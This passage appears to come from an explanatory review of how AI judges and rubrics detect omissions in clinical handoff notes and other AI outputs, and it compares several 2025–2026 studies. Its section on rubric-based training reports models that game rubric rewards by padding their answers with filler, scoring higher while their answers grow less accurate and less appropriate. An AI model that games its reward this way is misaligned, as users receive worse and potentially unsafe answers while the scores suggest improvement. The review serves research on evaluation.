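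A Dutch study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, found the same trade-off in 292 pairs of summaries. Blinded clinicians rated the AI versions as less complete but more concise, and about as accurate. The total scores did not differ, but both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the AI ones.

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, have a similar weakness. HealthDay (2026) reports a comparison of 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers on five recorded cases. The human notes scored higher in every case, and the AI notes fell furthest behind on thoroughness. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on AI summaries of patients' records while using them. When they found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing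 information more often than invented information.

AI can also make notes more complete. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared notes that emergency doctors wrote without AI with AI drafts that the doctors then edited. The edited notes were more complete, and the median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32.0 seconds. Doctors who spend barely a minute on a note probably leave out a good deal, which makes it easier for an AI draft to be more complete. The doctors could also add whatever the draft lacked.

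### Checking a note against a fixed list

Once a ward has a checklist, software can look for the items on it. *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback* describes an AI assistant, used in handoff training at the University of California, Los Angeles, that highlights checklist items nobody has discussed.

*AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts* tested whether a model could detect which items on a hospital's checklist were covered in invented conversations between nurses. Two nurses marked the items covered in each of 203 conversations. On the conversations kept back for testing, GPT-5.2 achieved an F1 of 0.85 for detecting the items. Its F1 was 0.89 for allergies, but 0.72 for "current status", which includes pending tests and interim plans, and 0.56 for significant events or complications. As with published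 checklists, the model did better on a narrow question than on a broad one.

The paper warns about false reassurance. If the model wrongly marks an item as covered, nobody asks about it, whereas if it misses something the nurse did say, somebody only wastes a moment asking again. By the nurses' labels, about one in nine of the conversations that GPT-5.2 marked as covering allergies did not cover them, though the labels counted an item as covered only if both nurses had ticked it.

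A fixed list also contains items that some patients don't need. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) tested software on 5,000 AI-generated SBAR notes with known gaps. A small model trained for the task reached an average F1 of 0.745, compared with 0.408 for a general model given only instructions. The score rose to 0.791 when the software first identified which items the patient's note needed, then looked for them. But an AI system produced the notes and the labels together, and gaps in real notes may be less regular.

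An AI judge can give a discharge summary a plausible total score while disagreeing with a clinician about which elements are present, as *CareTransition-Audit* (2026) points out. In that study, a clinician answered a set of questions about 50 real discharge summaries and found them 79.0% complete on average. The best AI model's ranking of the summaries correlated only moderately with the clinician's (0.537, where 1 would mean an identical order).

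### Notes with one known omission

To test whether a judge can find any important omission, researchers need to know exactly what each note is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built a set of such notes from transcripts of consultations that were simulated or written for research, with no real patients involved.

Two of their sources already paired each transcript with a clinician's note. When the team used AI to check 98 of these notes against the transcripts, it found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies in one collection, where missing facts were the most common kind, and 7.1 in the other. A judge that learned from these notes as correct answers would therefore be learning from examples that contain the kind of omissions it was meant to find.

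The team therefore built its own pairs:

1. A language model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note.
2. Three further AI checks looked for facts that were unsupported, trivial or missing from the list.
3. The team repaired the note until it contained every fact on the list.
4. They made a second copy with one error, either by removing a fact or by adding or altering one.
5. A panel of AI models checked that the change had worked and that the note still read naturally.

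This produced 500 pairs, of which the main test used 495. In 293 of those, the flawed note was missing a fact, and in the other 202 it contained an added false one.

Removing a fact was difficult because about a third of the facts in the complete clinical notes appeared more than once. When the team tried to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 of 126 attempts passed the final check. In many of the others, the fact still appeared somewhere in the note.

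The team also graded each fact's importance, a step that any measure of source coverage requires. Two AI models working without guidance agreed barely more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.18). Two models given a written grading guide reached a kappa of 0.66. The second comparison used different models and different facts, so the guide may not explain the whole improvement.

### Paired discrimination

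The main measure is how often a judge gives the flawed note a lower score than the complete one. Ties count as half:

paired discrimination = (pairs where the flawed note scores lower + half of the ties) ÷ all pairs

Paired discrimination is 0.5 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. One of the judges scored the flawed note lower in 43% of the omission pairs and gave both notes the same score in 41%. Counting each tie as half, its paired discrimination was about 0.63.

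This measure shows how well a judge can perform under ideal conditions. A hospital has only one version of each note, so it also needs to know how often the judge flags notes with omissions and how often it flags complete notes.

Fox and colleagues first tried eight versions of the usual approach, in which a judge reads the transcript and note and gives one overall verdict. These scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. On single notes, the best of the judges that gave a numerical score flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of complete ones, a difference that chance could explain.

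The researchers attribute this to the judge having no sentence to compare with the transcript when something is omitted, as it would with a false statement. Changing the instructions made little difference. One judge's prompt had included a line saying that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line did not help, and telling the judge to report omissions raised its paired discrimination only from 0.505 to 0.556.

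### General headings or facts from the source?

The team then compared judges that broke the task into parts. One scored the note on several broad aspects of quality, with an open question for each. Another wrote a checklist of about 25 items from each transcript and answered each one. A third extracted about 62 facts from the transcript and checked whether the note covered each one.

| What the judge worked from | Omissions | Added or altered content |
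|---|---|---|
| One overall question about accuracy and completeness (best version) | 0.634 | 0.939 |
| Broad dimensions of quality | 0.568 | 0.890 |
| About 25 checklist items from the transcript | 0.647 | 0.744 |
| About 62 facts from the transcript | 0.817 | 0.665 |

The judge with the longest list was by far the best at finding omissions and the worst at finding false additions. It scored each note by how many of the listed facts the note contained, so adding a false statement wouldn't lower the score. A hospital using this method would need a separate check for invented content.

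In the table, facts from the patient's own consultation seem to work better than general headings, although the 25-item checklist, which also came from the transcript, did barely better than one overall question. It may have been too short to include many of the facts that the team removed. On a smaller set of pairs, a list of about 39 facts did roughly as well as one of 62, so extra length seems to stop helping once a list is reasonably complete.

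Asking for a separate verdict on each fact improved the judge's score more than supplying the list of facts did. On the smaller set, an ordinary judge scored 0.570. Adding a list of facts to its prompt, while still asking for one overall rating, raised this to 0.634. Asking whether each fact was present raised it to 0.786, so the list accounts for about 30% of the total gain.

A ward could write closed questions without drawing on the patient's record, such as whether a note states the patient's code status and whether it says what to do if the patient gets worse. Fox and colleagues did not test a fixed format such as I-PASS or SBAR. Their broad dimensions described a note's quality, whereas I-PASS headings name content the note should contain, so the low score of 0.568 does not show how well a judge would do with I-PASS.

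A list drawn from Mrs Dunn's record could still include facts that no fixed format requires, such as the instruction not to restart her blood-pressure tablets. The experiments support that advantage only indirectly. Researchers could test it directly by giving the same judge the same notes, once with closed questions based on I-PASS and once with closed questions based on the source.

### Two working detectors

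A list of facts isn't enough to decide which notes a hospital should recheck. The judge with 62 facts flagged 98.7% of the complete notes under its original rule, because a sensible note leaves out much of what people say in a consultation. Averaging the verdicts didn't work well either, because one missing fact barely changes the share of facts found, even if it is a serious allergy. In a later version with about 38 facts per note, complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%.

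The team's first detector instead uses the importance of each fact. It lists the facts in the transcript, discards weak ones, grades the rest by importance and checks each against the note. It flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing. The second detector uses a single long prompt, produced by an automatic search that repeatedly rewrote an earlier prompt. The model lists the facts and checks them in one response, and it needs a large allowance for reasoning. The detector runs three times and flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10 in at least two runs.

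| | Fact-by-fact detector | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% (72 of 293) | 36.9% (108 of 293) |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% (60 of 151) | 58.9% (89 of 151) |
| Complete notes that it wrongly flagged | 2.7% (3 of 112) | 6.2% (7 of 112) |
| What the user receives | The missing fact and its importance | A score |
| Reported cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

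The single prompt finds more omissions, but a doctor who gets only a score of 9 has to reread the whole note. The doctor could check a specific alert, such as one that the patient's clindamycin allergy is missing, in seconds. Both detectors miss most omissions. People may do no better, since Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of planted omissions. That was a different task, so the comparison is rough.

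The advantage over ordinary judges depends on the model. Most of the tests used one GPT model without reasoning. Extra reasoning raised an ordinary judge's score from 0.570 to 0.670, still well below the 0.786 achieved with separate verdicts. With a Gemini model and a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, an ordinary judge caught 16.5% of omissions and the fact-by-fact detector caught 22.1%. Better models may therefore narrow the gap.

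The thresholds also failed when the team ran both detectors on 261 notes from three commercial AI scribes. Of these notes, 87 had a verified omission, and a panel had found no fault in the other 174.

| | Notes with an omission flagged | Other notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-by-fact detector, original rule | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt, original rule | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| Single prompt, new threshold | 32.2% | 5.2% |
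| Best ordinary judge, original rule | 29.9% | 9.8% |

Both detectors raised far more alarms on real notes than on the carefully repaired ones, because real notes leave out more facts. Some of those alarms may have been correct, since the panel could have overlooked omissions. With a new threshold, the single prompt caught slightly more omissions than the best ordinary judge and raised about half as many false alarms. The team chose that threshold using these same notes, which may make the result look better than it is. A hospital would have to set its own threshold using notes that its staff had already checked.

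When the fact-by-fact detector flagged one of the 87 notes, it usually identified the missing fact that the panel had verified (34 of 45 cases). Software made that comparison by matching words, so the figure is approximate.

### Is the test circular?

The fact-by-fact detector and the method that created the test both begin by listing the facts in a transcript, so the detector might do well because it checks for the kinds of fact that its designers chose to remove.

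Fox and colleagues give three main answers. First, the simpler judge with 62 facts did about as well on the same pairs, although it used different instructions and a different model to extract its facts. Second, their extraction method recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had listed for a separate set of consultations. Third, a physician reviewed ten notes on which the detector and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which system had produced which verdict, and sided with the detector on all ten.

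The first two answers make it unlikely that the result depends on one prompt or one model. The physician's rulings are weaker evidence, because there were only ten cases and the physician was the study's lead author and had designed the detector. In a separate exercise, the same physician graded ten facts that the detector had treated as critical. The physician agreed that only one was critical when grading blind, and that six were after reconsidering with more context. All ten still seemed clinically important.

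None of the answers fully deals with how the test defines an omission. The test counts a note as flawed if it lacks a fact on the team's list, a definition that suits any judge that lists facts from the transcript. The researchers acknowledge that nobody independent has confirmed that clinicians would consider these gaps documentation failures. They also work for Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools, and they recommend a detector they designed. They have published the test notes, prompts and verdicts, so others can check the main results.

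This test also differs from a hospital handoff in its source material. A consultation transcript is short and contains everything the two people said, whereas the record of a hospital stay may have hundreds of entries, written by many people and sometimes out of date. A detector would have to identify which facts still matter at the time of the handoff.

### When the fact is somewhere else in the note

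Both detectors failed when a note had lost its main statement of a fact but still mentioned the fact elsewhere. The fact-by-fact detector flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four, about as many as expected from its false-alarm rate.

Whether these are omissions is debatable, since a reader who goes through the whole note can find the fact. But in 55 of the 61 such pairs the team built, the surviving mention was under a different heading, where a reader could miss it. Suppose the allergy line in Mrs Dunn's note is blank, while the plan says to avoid penicillin because it makes her throat swell. A night doctor in a hurry might look only at the allergy line. A detector that searches the whole note would find the allergy in the plan and not flag the blank line.

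A fixed template could help here, because it specifies where the fact belongs. A checker that looked only at the allergy line would detect the blank without needing Mrs Dunn's record. Fox and colleagues suggest a similar approach, checking each section of a note separately, but have not tested it.

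## Can AI outputs be held to a template without losing the rest?

Medical professions have agreed on much of what a trial report or handoff should contain, but nobody has done this for most of the questions people ask AI systems. If someone photographs a plate of jollof rice and asks what it is and how to cook it, several good answers could share few details. AI judges are poor at open questions about what is missing, as Fox and colleagues found with clinical notes, so asking one whether the answer is complete would be unreliable. A fixed list of required facts would mark down a good answer that included different ones.

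### GAMUT: a checklist that allows for choice

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes GAMUT, a test from Meta designed to avoid both problems. It has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them from smart glasses. For each question, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro searched the web and drafted a structured rubric, which trained annotators then revised. The rubric can contain five types of item, and fixed rules turn each type into simple checks.

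| Type of item | Example | Resulting checks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple knowledge | The name of the dish | One |
| Strict list | Its core ingredients, all of them necessary | One for each ingredient |
| Flexible list | Other dishes that use an ingredient, where any of several would do | A minimum number from the list, with extra credit for more |
| Process | The steps by which an object reached its modern form | One for each step, and one for the order |
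| Relationship | How one option compares with another | One for the other option, and one for each point of comparison |

A list or process can also have a "meta-insight", a pattern across its members. For example, if cooks make a dish with many different red meats, the meta-insight is that it nearly always contains some red meat.

Every item also belongs to one of three importance tiers. Answer-critical items are essential, valuable items clearly improve the answer, and context items give helpful background. Optional details drop one tier when the rules turn them into checks. For example, a critical flexible list of seven dishes becomes one critical check, that the answer names at least two of them, and seven valuable checks, one for each dish. If a list has more than seven options, the rules replace the individual checks with a few higher minimums, so that the rubric doesn't fill up with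 dozens of minor checks.

An AI judge then gives each check one of four verdicts: met, partly met, missing or contradicted. If M, P, S and C are the numbers of checks with each verdict, the score for a tier is:

s = (M + 0.5P − 2C) ÷ (M + P + S + 2C)

An answer that meets six checks, partly meets two, misses one and contradicts one gets:

s = (6 + 1 − 2) ÷ (6 + 2 + 1 + 2) = 5 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.45

If the answer had left out the contradicted fact instead of getting it wrong, it would have scored 7 ÷ 10, or 0.70. The formula therefore gives a higher score for omitting a fact than for contradicting it.

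The final score is a weighted average, with 60% for the critical tier, 30% for the valuable tier and 10% for context. These weights limit how far minor details can make up for a serious fault, but an answer with such a fault can still outscore one without it. An answer that meets every critical check and nothing else scores 0.60. An answer that scores 0.45 on the critical tier because it contradicts an essential fact still gets 0.61 overall if it scores 0.8 on the valuable tier and 1 on context.

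The checks also cover only what is in the rubric. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that naming a valid dish outside the seven listed "neither helps nor hurts". An answer with two listed dishes gets the same credit whether or not it adds three equally good unlisted ones, and an answer with five valid but unlisted dishes fails the critical check. An answer also loses no credit for a false statement on a subject that no check covers.

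Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models, at 58.7%. Its answers missed 29.2% of the checks and contradicted 4.1%, and every other model also omitted far more than it got wrong. Because Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the judge, Chen and colleagues repeated the scoring with Claude Opus 4.8 and got the same ranking, which makes a biased judge unlikely. But both judges used rubrics that Gemini 3.1 Pro had drafted, so Gemini models could still have benefited if they tend to find and mention the same facts.

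### Covering an item without getting it right

*ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on tasks such as summarising legal cases and writing clinical notes. Experts designed or validated a checklist of 5 to 41 items for each of the 11 tasks. For each item, software extracted any relevant content from the model's text, and an AI judge compared it with the corresponding content from an expert's text.

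The models wrote something relevant for more than 67% of the items, yet the best model's average F1 for matching the experts' content was only 26.8 out of 100. Across all the tasks, texts that covered more items tended to match the experts slightly better, but in summaries of companies' environmental and social reports, they matched less well. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the layout of these reports shows a model which headings to cover, but not which facts matter most to the reader.

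The low F1 does not mean that three-quarters of the content was false, because an item counted towards precision only if the expert's text contained it. A true detail that the expert had left out could therefore count against the model. The models also date from early 2025 or before. Still, the gap shows that when a heading accepts any text, the fact that it has been filled in is weak evidence that the right content is there.

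*Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) used the same 26-item legal checklist with 12 models, most of them newer, and defined the items in the prompt. Even so, summaries by the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a recall of only 55.3% for the checklist's content. Omissions were worst for items that arise in few cases, such as settlements. When models worked through the documents in chunks and extracted the checklist items as they went, recall was on average 28 points higher than in the leading models' summaries. Models could therefore extract much of the information that they left out when writing a whole summary at once.

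Dou and colleagues also measured what the checklist did not cover. Software set aside every passage in a summary that addressed one of the 26 items, then listed the facts in the remaining text, such as that the case is closed. Of the experts' summaries, 78% contained such facts, with an average of 6.8 per summary.

The models rarely chose the same unlisted facts as the experts. GPT-4.1 did best, with an F1 of 17.3 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 7.3. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 gave about 18% of their summaries to unlisted content, compared with 11% for the experts, but most of what they added differed from what an expert considered worth including. The study had no summaries written without the checklist, so it can't show whether the prompt made the models neglect other facts.

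### What happens when a model trains on a checklist

The evidence about training is stronger. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. When the score comes from a rubric, the model may learn to satisfy the listed criteria in ways that make its answers worse.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical questions, each with its own rubric. Three leading AI models then compared its answers with those of the untrained version. When given the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%.

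| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics' weighting is a likely explanation. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depended on whether the content was correct or the answer avoided a fault. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link to rubric weighting as a correlation, and they ran each version of the training only once. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, also from 2026, likewise reports that models pad their answers with filler to satisfy "completeness" criteria.

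*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether adding up the criteria is to blame. Suppose a rubric for a question about a feverish newborn has four equally weighted criteria: seek urgent care, offer feeds, check the temperature and avoid heavy clothing. An answer that omits only urgent care scores 75%. If the four criteria instead form a group that counts only when all are met, the same answer scores zero.

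The researchers trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, in several ways. They measured how well its answers covered criteria like those used in training. They measured appropriateness separately, using physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

| Training method | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
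| Adding up separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Adding up separate criteria, with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Grouping the same criteria | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewriting the groups and adding "failure clauses" | 35.0 | 36.8 |

A failure clause names a fault that cancels credit for the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. Grouping with these clauses recovered almost two-fifths of the lost appropriateness, but the model still scored far lower than before training, and its answers were still about three times as long. Credit from one group could also still make up for a failure in another.

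A test on the untrained model's answers shows why the usual method goes wrong. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, but deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about the same change as from a harmless rewording. After training, the model's answer to "My baby has a fever" was almost 11,000 characters long and still failed both of the physicians' criteria.

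AI judges scored these answers, so the results do not show what would happen to patients. The harm depended on the subject and on how the researchers used the rubric dataset. Training on writing tasks improved the model's appropriateness score. When the researchers trained the medical model to imitate example answers supplied with the same rubrics, appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage also improved.

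These experiments show that training a model on a list can damage qualities the list barely covers, such as accuracy and clarity. They don't establish that trained models leave out more unlisted facts. The trained models wrote much more than before, and nobody counted how many important unlisted facts their answers gained or lost.

*RubricArmor* (2026) describes two other remedies. One repairs faults in a rubric before training starts. The other, Rubric Dropout, removes a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the model doesn't keep training on the same list.

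### Searching for missing criteria

Another approach is to look for gaps in the rubric before using it. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, describe a system that writes rubrics without human help. It drafts five, keeps the one that best separates answers by a strong model from those by a weak one, and then adds criteria. One of its steps, called completeness probing, searches for omissions:

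1. A model writes an answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion in the current rubric.
2. A second AI reviewer, with only the question and the answer, lists what a good answer would still need.
3. Another model turns the relevant gaps into new criteria, unless the rubric already covers them.

The reviewer in step 2 does not have the rubric, so the existing criteria cannot influence its review. It also criticises an actual answer, which may be easier than finding what is missing from a list.

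To measure success, the team ranked eight AI answers to each question with the generated rubric and again with an expert's rubric, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

| Stage in the first round | Correlation with experts' rankings | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Best draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| After adding criteria from the other drafts and from the question | 0.362 | 24.6 |
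| After looking for faults in deliberately bad answers | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| After completeness probing | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| After removing misleading criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |

Completeness probing raised the correlation by 0.007. A change that small could be noise, since the final results on the four sets of questions had standard errors of 0.009 to 0.083. Looking for faults in bad answers and removing misleading criteria both helped more. A second round of the whole process brought the correlation to 0.428.

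This test may undervalue the search for omissions. If a new criterion covers something important that the experts forgot, it won't improve the rubric's agreement with theirs and might reduce it. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that human experts always review the generated rubrics.

The search is also limited for handoffs because the AI reviewer in step 2 doesn't see a patient's record. It might suggest a general criterion about hearing or communication, but it could not discover that Mrs Dunn is deaf in one ear.

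### Five ways to look beyond the list

Checking Mrs Dunn's note against the ward's closed items shows only that it omits the awaited blood test. The note also omits the stopped blood-pressure tablets, the suspected clot and the deaf ear, and there are at least five ways to look for those omissions.

The ward could add a conditional item, such as "if the team stopped a medicine today, name it and say whether to restart it". This would cover the tablets without cluttering the notes of patients who had no medicine stopped. But the checker would need the medication record to know whether the item applies, and the ward can only write conditions for problems it has thought of.

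**Flexible lists.** GAMUT's approach suits questions with many acceptable answers, but it suits Mrs Dunn's note less well. If the ward required any two risks from a list of common ones, the note might pass by mentioning her confusion and her penicillin allergy while omitting the suspected clot. A flexible list prevents needless alarms when one detail can replace another, but mentioning other risks can't replace mentioning a possible clot.

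An **"anything else important" slot** could prompt the day doctor to mention all three facts and adds little work, but a checker can't verify an answer of "no" from the note alone. Gavel shows one way to assess unlisted content, but it needs an expert's summary for comparison, and a ward that already had one would not need the note.

Fox and colleagues built such lists from short consultations. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that builds them from the much longer records of hospital stays. The system learned from 5,000 stays which sentences in the notes doctors had reflected in their own summaries. For a new patient, it picks the 100 sentences a doctor would be most likely to include, and an AI judge looks for each one in the AI-written summary.

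Two clinicians reviewed OmitEHR's ten strongest suggestions for each of 25 patients, without knowing which system had made them. On average, 5.6 of the ten were meaningful omissions according to at least one clinician. A system that used a language model to rate the importance of every sentence averaged 3.3 and cost about six times as much. OmitEHR took less than 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents per summary.

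The clinicians' time would cost more than that. Both rejected about 44% of the suggestions, so a doctor handing over 20 patients might have to read 200 suggestions, 87 of them not worth adding. A hospital could show fewer, but might then miss some real omissions. The review also did not measure how many omissions the system missed.

A more basic limit is that OmitEHR learns from what doctors usually write. If they seldom mention hearing problems in their summaries, the system will tend to rank Mrs Dunn's deaf ear too low to check. It could therefore repeat the habits a ward wants to correct. Lin and colleagues also tested summaries of whole hospital stays, where the important facts may differ from those a night doctor needs.

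In a **separate open review**, a colleague would read the note and ask what else might matter tonight. Someone who has met Mrs Dunn might know that she nods at questions she has not heard, even if nobody wrote it down. None of the other checks can recover an unrecorded fact unless the day doctor remembers it. But a review takes several minutes per patient, and the colleague may be as tired and hurried as the day doctor.

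| Check | What it could find in Mrs Dunn's note | Main cost | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ward's eight closed items | The awaited blood test | A few seconds | The other three facts |
| Conditional items | The stopped tablets | More items to maintain, and access to the record | Anything without a written condition |
| Flexible list of risks | Possibly nothing | Writing a suitable list | The suspected clot |
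| "Anything else important" | Any of the four, if the doctor thinks of it | About a minute of writing | Whatever the doctor forgets |
| List drawn from her record | All four, if the system ranks them highly enough | A few cents, and time spent on false alarms | Unrecorded or low-ranked facts |
| Open review by a colleague | Any of the four | Several minutes | Whatever the colleague does not notice |

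If the day doctor corrected every omission the checks revealed, the closed items would raise the note's coverage of the source from eight of twelve facts to nine (75%). A conditional item about medicines would bring it to ten (83%). A list drawn from the record could bring it to twelve, or to eleven if the deaf ear ranked too low to be included.

### Giving serious omissions more weight

The suspected clot and the deaf ear still count equally in these percentages. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, propose scoring completeness and correctness separately, and capping the score if a safety-critical fact is missing. A ward might, for instance, cap at 50% the score of any note that omits the suspected clot, however many minor facts it contains.

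Their review describes a study by Ismail and colleagues that shows why a cap might help. Clinicians wrote 184 criteria for five deliberately difficult cases and weighted each criterion by importance. Leading models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of the most critical ones. An unweighted average would have hidden much of that difference. Five difficult cases can't show how often this happens in ordinary care, and the cap is still only a proposal.

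### Which combinations have researchers tested?

Most of the tests cover one or two of these methods together, and few involve a clinician who could act on the result.

| Combination | Status |
|---|---|
| Flexible lists, importance tiers and simple checks (GAMUT) | Tested for scoring 14 models' answers to everyday questions |
| Fixed checklist plus a comparison of unlisted facts (Gavel) | Tested for scoring legal summaries against an expert's version |
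| Grouped criteria plus failure clauses | Tested in training; recovered part of the lost quality |
| AI-written rubric plus a search for missing criteria (Rubricon) | Tested; the search itself added little |
| Ranking of facts in the record plus a check for each (OmitEHR) | Tested on 25 hospital stays |
| Separate scores for completeness and correctness, with a cap for critical omissions | Proposed |
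| Handoff template plus a list from the record plus an open review by a colleague | Proposed |

A trial could randomise shifts to the template alone, the template with a list from the record, or both with a colleague's review. Assessors with the full record would count the important facts still missing from the final notes, and the researchers would record how long each handoff took. Mrs Dunn's case seems to call for all three together, since each could find something the others miss, though more checks also mean more false alarms.
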